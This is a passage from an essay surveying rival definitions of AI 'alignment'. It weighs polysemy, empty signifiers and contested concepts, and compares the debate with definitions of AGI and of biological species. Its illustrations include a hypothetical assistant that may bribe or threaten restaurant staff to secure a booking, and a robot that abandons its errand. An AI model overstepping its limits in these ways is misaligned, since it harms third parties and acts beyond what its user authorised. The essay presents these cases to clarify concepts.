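Kirk and colleagues explain the disagreement with an idea from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An *empty signifier* is a word with no fixed referent, which different groups can fill with their own meanings. For example, rival candidates can all promise "change", and each voter can imagine the change they want. In Laclau's theory, this emptiness also helps those in power keep their position, because the word appears to name a universal aim. A *floating signifier* takes its meaning from its context and doesn't carry the same implication about power.

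Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" resembles an empty signifier. Researchers have applied it to standards, motives, communication norms, expectations and the avoidance of suffering, among other things. The word can stay empty only in abstract discussion, because anyone who collects data to train a model has to choose which behaviour to ask about and who defines the words.

Their framework classifies datasets by these two decisions. The behaviour may be *broad*, such as giving a good answer, or *specific*, such as being harmless. The definitions may be *prescriptive*, where the developer supplies detailed guidelines, or *descriptive*, where annotators use their own judgement.

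| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | OpenAI asked which summary was best, but described in detail what makes a summary good | A public website asked which of two answers was better, with no explanation of "better" |
| Specific | Google told annotators what counted as safe, based on its own AI principles | Anthropic asked for the more harmful answer without defining harm |

A developer who uses prescriptive definitions treats disagreement between annotators as an error, while one who uses descriptive definitions may want to study it. High agreement in a prescriptive dataset shows that annotators followed the guidelines, but they may still have different ideas of safety.

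The least defined use of "alignment" that Kirk and colleagues found was in a study that asked people how much an edit improved a response's "alignment with human values", without naming or defining any values. Each annotator had to decide alone what the word meant, but the study still produced a number that appeared to measure alignment.

Kirk and colleagues make a persuasive argument about power. If a few crowdworkers in the United States decide what "harmless" means, a developer may present their judgements as those of humanity, and a vague word makes this harder to notice. But "empty" is too strong, because they accept that people disagree less at the extremes than at the margins, and that annotators probably all assume a language model shouldn't seek to harm life or property. Since the word does exclude something, "floating" might describe it better.

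The framework also covers only part of the disagreement. It classifies data about a model's behaviour, so it leaves out worries about hidden goals and the view that a deployed system should be judged together with the institutions around it. Kirk and colleagues want developers to state which of the four options they have chosen, but don't recommend any of them.

### The comparison with general intelligence

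Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies Gallie's criteria to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in at least as many ways as alignment. He finds that "AGI" is a term of praise, that it is internally complex and open to revision, and that rivals use it knowing that others dispute their use. He rejects the usual explanation for the disagreement, that the science is young, and predicts that evidence about what AI can do won't be enough to end it.

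Proposed definitions of AGI measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" measures how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Another proposal, by 33 authors, compares an AI's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones applied these and other definitions to the claim that current systems were already AGI because they beat educated adults at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on performance supported the claim.

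Aguilera Briones describes the three measures as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity. This is in tension with his use of Gallie. If people are measuring different quantities, they may not be disputing the same concept, and the remedy would be to give the quantities different names. Gallie introduced the exemplar to deal with this possibility, but Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the rivals share one.

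Researchers who disagree about what general intelligence is have a better claim to a shared exemplar than those who disagree about alignment, since nearly all of them compare machines with human intelligence, an existing example they can study. They may also come to agree that a particular system is generally intelligent without agreeing on a definition, because a system that did well enough on every measure would meet all the definitions.

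This is less likely for alignment. More capability can help a machine pass several tests of intelligence at once, but it would not let Mark's recommender satisfy both Mark and the public if they wanted incompatible things.

### What the rival diagnoses predict

Three other explanations do not draw on Gallie or Laclau. Jha and colleagues favour *polysemy*, the view that "alignment" simply has several meanings. BlueDot Impact attributes the disagreement partly to the newness of the field, in which case the vocabulary may settle as researchers learn more. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* lends this some support by calling the normative and institutional sides of alignment comparatively under-theorised. A third possibility is that researchers share one concept but hold different conceptions of it. All five explanations fit the present disagreement,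 but they lead to different predictions.

| Diagnosis | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemy | People adopt separate terms, and most of the argument stops | They distinguish the meanings and keep fighting over the plain word |
| Young field | One specification spreads as theories and tests improve | Better evidence leaves the range of definitions unchanged |
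| One concept, several conceptions | The core formula survives while specifications differ, perhaps permanently | Many researchers reject the core formula itself |
| Empty signifier | Agreement lasts only while the word stays vague | Rival groups accept a precise definition and the word keeps its appeal |
| Essentially contested concept | Each side keeps claiming the word, with arguments the others take seriously | The sides stop caring who has the word, or one wins them all over |

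The most useful test is whether a dispute over a word continues after someone distinguishes its meanings. Gallie thought that disputes over democracy do, because each side still insists that its own use is the proper one. For alignment, the results so far are mixed. BlueDot Impact lists ten other definitions beside its own without trying to refute them, and researchers who write "intent alignment" have already stopped claiming the unqualified word for their own meaning. These examples suggest that "alignment" is polysemous rather than essentially contested, at least between groups that work on different problems.

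People within a group do sometimes keep arguing. Leike and Christiano both define alignment by what somebody wants from a machine, but they disagree about whether the machine has to succeed or only try. They seem to hold two conceptions of one concept, and they might settle their disagreement if one definition proved more useful. The case for essential contestation is strongest where people define alignment by human values and also use the word as praise. A company, its critics and a government could all accept that definition, understand one another's objections, and still refuse to let anyone else decide which systems deserve to be called aligned.

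## Whether a single definition would help or hinder research

Researchers could adopt a single definition of alignment without first establishing which of the word's current meanings is the true one, much as engineers can standardise the size of a screw. This would be worth doing if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, ranks work on a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness and argues that shared terms could speed up learning and coordination. It includes "alignment" among the terms that need attention, because the word can mean alignment with a single user or with the values of a whole society.

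### Comparable results and clear rules

A single definition would make it easier to combine results. In 2026, two teams studied how AI agents behave in groups but measured alignment differently. De Marzo and others counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. Shen and others (not the Shen teams that surveyed the field) used models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured how well the agents' solutions respected the constitution's ethical principles. They found that groups of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics.

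In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence cites both studies as evidence that aligned individuals can form misaligned groups, but concedes that they use different notions of alignment. If peers talked an agent out of a racist default opinion, the agent would become less aligned by De Marzo's measure and probably more aligned by Shen's.

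McKinlay and colleagues want common tests for a similar reason. When researchers each invent their own simulation, they can't easily tell whose method works best. One test they suggest is to measure a person's values with methods from psychology and check whether an agent can reproduce them. But researchers could share this test without sharing a definition. Someone who thinks alignment means following instructions could accept that one agent reproduced a person's values better than another, but deny that this made it better aligned.

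Vague terms cause more trouble in rules, because someone has to decide whether a system complies. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Under BlueDot Impact's definition, development could resume once developers could reliably make AI do what its creators intend, but the pause might never end if alignment also requires settling whose values count.

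However, lawmakers often manage with imprecise words. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms used in AI policy, points out that people can disagree about the boundaries of "the environment" without making environmental policy meaningless. A law could likewise use "alignment" to describe its purpose and more precise terms to state what companies must do.

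### Whether anyone can test for misalignment

Großmann uses the example of the AI that invents the Transformer in 2000 to illustrate the rule that people should fix a system's target before they see the results. This rule also keeps claims of misalignment testable. If any bad outcome were enough to show misalignment, no evidence could show that the diagnosis was wrong.

Outcomes can still be good evidence once there is a target. Suppose Mark had written down before the launch that his recommender should increase engagement without making users more hostile to people who vote differently. A careful experiment would then count for or against the recommender, depending on whether it showed that users had become more hostile because of it.

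Fixing the target is hard, as Großmann acknowledges, because people disagree about what it should be, often don't know what they want or what it would lead to, and change their minds. The paper describes an AI that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to another molecule. This help seems harmless, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar interaction. A target based only on what people knew at the time would miss this danger, but taking account of every later discovery would make the target impossible to check in advance.

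An AI can also change the target, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. After a year, users of Mark's recommender might have come to enjoy a hostile feed. If Mark judged the system by their new values, he would find it better aligned than at launch. He could avoid this by keeping the original target, but then he would also ignore users who had changed their minds for good reasons.

Großmann's argument supports *explicit* definitions more than a single one. If one laboratory commits in advance to following users' instructions and another to a published list of ethical principles, both can make testable claims. But developers who choose their own target can choose an easy one. Mark, for example, could choose engagement as his target and meet it. A shared definition might prevent this if it specified whose interests a target had to include.

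### Whether loose usage makes AI look safer

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls "alignment" a dangerous word. The essay lists five problems with how people use it:

- They confuse a model's being aligned with having good evidence that it is.
- They call models "aligned" when they should ask how aligned they are, since no model is perfectly aligned.
- They confuse getting a tool to behave as intended with getting an agent to understand people's values well enough to be trusted with great power.
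- They suggest that current methods will work on superintelligent systems.
- They assume that solving the technical problem would prevent a catastrophe.

According to the essay, all five make the situation seem better than it is. A company that announces its new model is "very aligned" may mean only that the model seemed to follow instructions, but a government minister might conclude that the model could safely run a power grid.

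Loose usage can also make AI look worse than it is. Under Jha and colleagues' ideal of task reliability, even a mistranslated idiom counts as misalignment, so a report of "thousands of misaligned outputs" could make a harmless translation program sound dangerous.

A single definition would solve only some of these problems. If everyone adopted intent alignment, people would be less likely to confuse obedience with shared values. But a company could still claim on poor evidence that its model was intent aligned, or assume that its methods would work on a much more capable model. Readers would need to know how the company had tested the model as well as what it meant by "aligned".

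### What one definition might hide or exclude

A definition can hide a dispute about values by using words that everyone accepts. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix of Durham University argues that "human values" can't be a usable target, because the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until none are left. Words such as "justice" and "welfare" still apply to everybody, but they are too general to guide a machine. Somebody has to fill in the details, and Kirk and colleagues object that talk of shared human values hides whose interpretation a developer has used.

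One reply is to define alignment by a procedure rather than a set of values. In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. People could then agree on what alignment is while still disagreeing about values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but points out that people would then have to define a fair process. LaCroix adds that developers might translate the agreed principles badly into an objective, and that outsiders might be unable to check. These difficulties would make alignment hard to achieve, but they don't show that the definition is wrong.

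A definition may also favour whatever is easy to measure. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The police want to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crimes, so developers train the program on past arrests. Arrests depend partly on where officers already patrol, so the program sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, who make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. If researchers defined success as predicting arrests, they would have to call this program a success. LaCroix, citing Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, argues that popular benchmarks can affect a whole field in this way. Once one kind of model scores well, researchers have a reason to keep improving it, and other approaches lose support.

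LaCroix goes further and claims that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a system's objective and people's true objective could use that measurement to design a better objective. This seems too strong, because people can often tell that a measure is bad before they have a better one, as LaCroix does with arrests. A survey of crime victims might reveal the gap in one city but be too slow and expensive to use for training the program.

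People measure alignment even when they leave it undefined. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found a study that used ratings to measure alignment with "human values" without naming those values. If the study had defined alignment, critics could at least have argued that its ratings measured something else.

Baum warns in *Disentangling AI Alignment* (2025) that researchers who concentrate on one aim may neglect others. In one of the paper's stories, humanity discovers the correct moral theory and builds it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot never comes back, because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people. If alignment meant only acting morally, this robot would be perfectly aligned, and a researcher trying to get robots to do the shopping would not be working on alignment.

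She could continue her research under another name, but a field's name can affect who reviews a paper and who funds the work. Jha and colleagues recommend separate reviewer pools, which might protect her from reviewers who think her subject isn't real alignment, but could also give the groups even less reason to read each other's work.

### Four proposals for clearer language

Four of these works propose more careful ways of talking about alignment, and they give different answers in another of Baum's cases. In this case, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, but it may have bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager.

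McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process in which humans and autonomous agents try to express abstract values and put them into practice, while coping with the limits of their own thinking and with conflicts between groups. People identify the relevant values, turn them into something a system can act on, and correct the system in response to feedback. Because values change with circumstances, a system that was aligned at launch may not stay aligned. In Adam's case, McKinlay and colleagues would presumably ask whether Peter can find out about the bribe and teach Adam not to do it again.

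Großmann is sympathetic to this definition because it treats alignment as continuing work. But the definition fits badly with the demand for a target fixed in advance. A company could take part in the process by collecting feedback for years while its system got steadily worse. McKinlay and colleagues also write about "reaching an aligned state", so they still need a way to tell when a system has reached it.

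LaCroix's definition, based on the principal-agent problem, describes when misalignment can arise rather than what alignment is. One of its two conditions is missing information, which economists divide into several kinds. Peter can't see how Adam got the table, which is *moral hazard*. He may not have known when he chose Adam that it was willing to threaten people, which is *adverse selection*. And if he suspects a bribe, he may be unable to prove it, which is *non-verifiability*. LaCroix would also consider the restaurant's staff and the couple who might otherwise have had the table.

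On this account, people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it, and institutions have to keep answering these questions. The definition is broad enough to cover a pocket calculator, since its users usually don't know how it works. LaCroix writes only that a problem *can* arise in such conditions, so the definition doesn't determine whether one exists.

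Baum asks people who call a system aligned to be more specific. The *aim* is the kind of standard that applies, such as safety, law, morality or the user's intentions. Each aim also needs a particular standard, such as utilitarianism for morality. The *scope* is either the outcome or the way the system achieved it, and the *constituency* is the person or group whose standards count. The outcome of Adam's booking is aligned with Peter's intentions. If Peter approves of threats, Adam's method is also aligned with his intentions, but it still violates society's moral standards. Two people who disagreed about whether Adam was aligned might still agree on all of this.

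For Baum, alignment is also a matter of degree. How well a system is aligned with a standard depends only on the proportion of its behaviour that meets that standard. Suppose one assistant lies about the size of the party once in a thousand bookings, and another threatens a manager equally often. By a standard that forbids both, they are equally well aligned. People who used this measure would probably want to give serious failures more weight, and would then have to agree on the weights.

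Jha and colleagues ask authors to state what they are aligning and to what, and to use qualified terms. For researchers who worry about a future takeover but can experiment only on today's models, they suggest the term "preference alignment". A system is aligned in this sense if it has something like preferences and those preferences are desirable by some standard. Sceptics could then dispute that current models have preferences without also arguing about whether a takeover is likely.

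Jha and colleagues also want researchers concerned with society to distinguish harm caused by poor training data from harm caused by malicious use, because the remedies differ. Training a face-recognition program on more dark-skinned faces might make it more accurate for black people, but that wouldn't reassure someone who feared what the police would do with an accurate program.

Qualified terms can be ambiguous too. "Intent alignment" has at least two definitions, Christiano's and Hubinger's, so an author who uses it still has to say which one they mean.

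| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinlay and colleagues | Alignment is a continuing process | When a system counts as aligned | Testers who need a verdict by a certain date |
| LaCroix | The conditions in which a problem can arise | How much misalignment is acceptable | Engineers who regard governance as a separate subject |
| Baum | The details that a claim of alignment must include | Which aim comes first when aims conflict | People who worry about hidden goals, since the measure counts behaviour |
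| Jha and colleagues | Authors must name the object and the target | Which object and target to choose | Anyone who wants the plain word to have one meaning |

The proposals are more compatible than they look. An author could accept LaCroix's explanation of how problems arise and still describe a particular result in Baum's terms. Jha and colleagues' rule would add something to Baum's taxonomy, because Baum describes the target of alignment in detail but assumes that the thing being aligned is an artificial agent rather than, say, a company that uses one.

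### Definitions for building, studying and regulating AI

The best definition may depend on its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three purposes for defining AI: building it, studying its effects on society and regulating it. Its review covers terms for advanced AI and leaves "aligned AI" for later work, but the same purposes seem to apply to that term. An engineer working on Mark's recommender needs a target that a program can pursue or at least test. A sociologist studying polarisation needs a definition broad enough to include the company, its users and its advertisers. A regulator needs one that the company can apply before launch and a court can apply afterwards.

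The review cites Jonas Schuett's requirements that a legal definition be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and cover neither too much nor too little. McKinlay and colleagues' definition is flexible but not precise enough for a court. A definition based on the developer's intentions is easier to apply, but it would cover too little if the law was meant to prevent polarisation.

Lawmakers who choose precise wording too early can also get it wrong. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold, initially 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that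 could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. A law that defined an aligned model as one that passed a particular benchmark could likewise become outdated, or developers could meet its wording while defeating its purpose.

Courts might not apply a definition of alignment even if researchers agreed on it. In many countries, judges interpret the words of a law by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning.

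Purposes also differ within engineering. Kirk and colleagues advise developers who can't define their aim well to ask annotators broad questions, such as which of two answers is better. The annotators may reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about. However, the developers won't learn why annotators preferred an answer, and some annotators may just pick the longer one. A team building a model only to summarise fiction can more easily name the qualities it wants. A single detailed definition of harm would suit developers who want to enforce one policy, but it would suppress the disagreement others want to study.

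### How biologists manage with several definitions of a species

Biologists have argued about the definition of a species for much longer than researchers have argued about alignment. According to *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation*, most definitions share the idea that a species is part of a lineage of populations with its own evolutionary path. Biologists disagree mainly about the criteria for recognising a species. Authors in alignment research similarly share a core formula but specify it differently.

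The choice of species concept can greatly change how many species are counted. The *biological species concept* depends on mate choice and its consequences, or roughly on which populations interbreed. The *diagnostic phylogenetic species concept* uses distinctive features to identify populations with separate evolutionary histories. In *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016) randomly sampled 200 species from a list of 9,159 biological species of birds and examined museum specimens of each. They found an average of 1.97 phylogenetic species per biological species, which implies a world total of about 18,043.

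Biological research has advanced despite such differences, as *Advances in biodiversity* acknowledges, but they matter when scientists compare and combine data from many sources. They also matter in conservation. *On the Phylogenetic History of the Sanje Mangabey* explains that conservationists need to spend much more if they treat distinct subspecies as species, but may lose genetic diversity if they treat them all as one. Disagreement about how to classify Africa's red colobus monkeys has influenced which ones conservationists prioritize.

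Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, asked the expert groups that assess extinction risk how they decide what counts as a species. Of the 82 groups concerned with species covered by CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade, 68 did not use the treaty's lists. Such mismatches can create legal loopholes. But Garnett and colleagues compared the sources of the lists, so the figure probably overstates how much the experts disagree about species. In a similar comparison with the treaty on migratory animals, the marine turtle group had the same species as the treaty and counted as different only because it cited no source.

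The freedom to differ has advantages. One group's chair described the groups as "nimble and unconstrained", able to accept a proposed new species at once and reverse the decision later. This could help save an animal that might die out while biologists waited for better evidence. Parties to a treaty have reasons to move more slowly, since a change of name or classification can have legal consequences in many countries. Parties to the migratory animals treaty took three meetings over ten years to replace an old list of birds. Alignment researchers and regulators may have similar reasons to use different standards.

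Bird specialists have nevertheless moved closer to agreement. They had four competing world lists a decade ago and now have two, and the Red List uses criteria that in effect apply the biological species concept to all birds. But even lists that shared this concept differed substantially in how many species they recognised.

Barrowclough and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Three of them each examined a third of the sample, and their averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48 phylogenetic species per biological species. The distributions didn't differ significantly, and each person looked at different birds, so the gap may not reflect any disagreement about the concept. Applied to the full list, though, the lowest average would give about 15,200 species and the highest about 22,700. Alignment researchers who adopt a shared definition should likewise check whether they apply it the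 same way.

Garnett and colleagues advise against imposing one species concept on everyone because they think it would be impractical and might alienate the volunteers who do much of the work. They see a better case for agreement within a group of related organisms. Several mammal groups have adopted or are adopting a "traffic light" system developed by cat specialists, which scores the physical, genetic and geographical evidence for a proposed species and classes it as red, amber or green. Each group can adapt the criteria to its own animals. Similarly, jailbreak researchers could agree on terms without expecting researchers who study cultural norms to use them.

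Barrowclough and colleagues could count bird species by a new definition because museums had kept the specimens. Alignment researchers often lack a comparable record, but they could create one by publishing their models' outputs, the instructions that produced them and the target they had in mind. If a paper reports only that 92% of a model's answers were aligned, a reader with a different definition can't reassess those answers.
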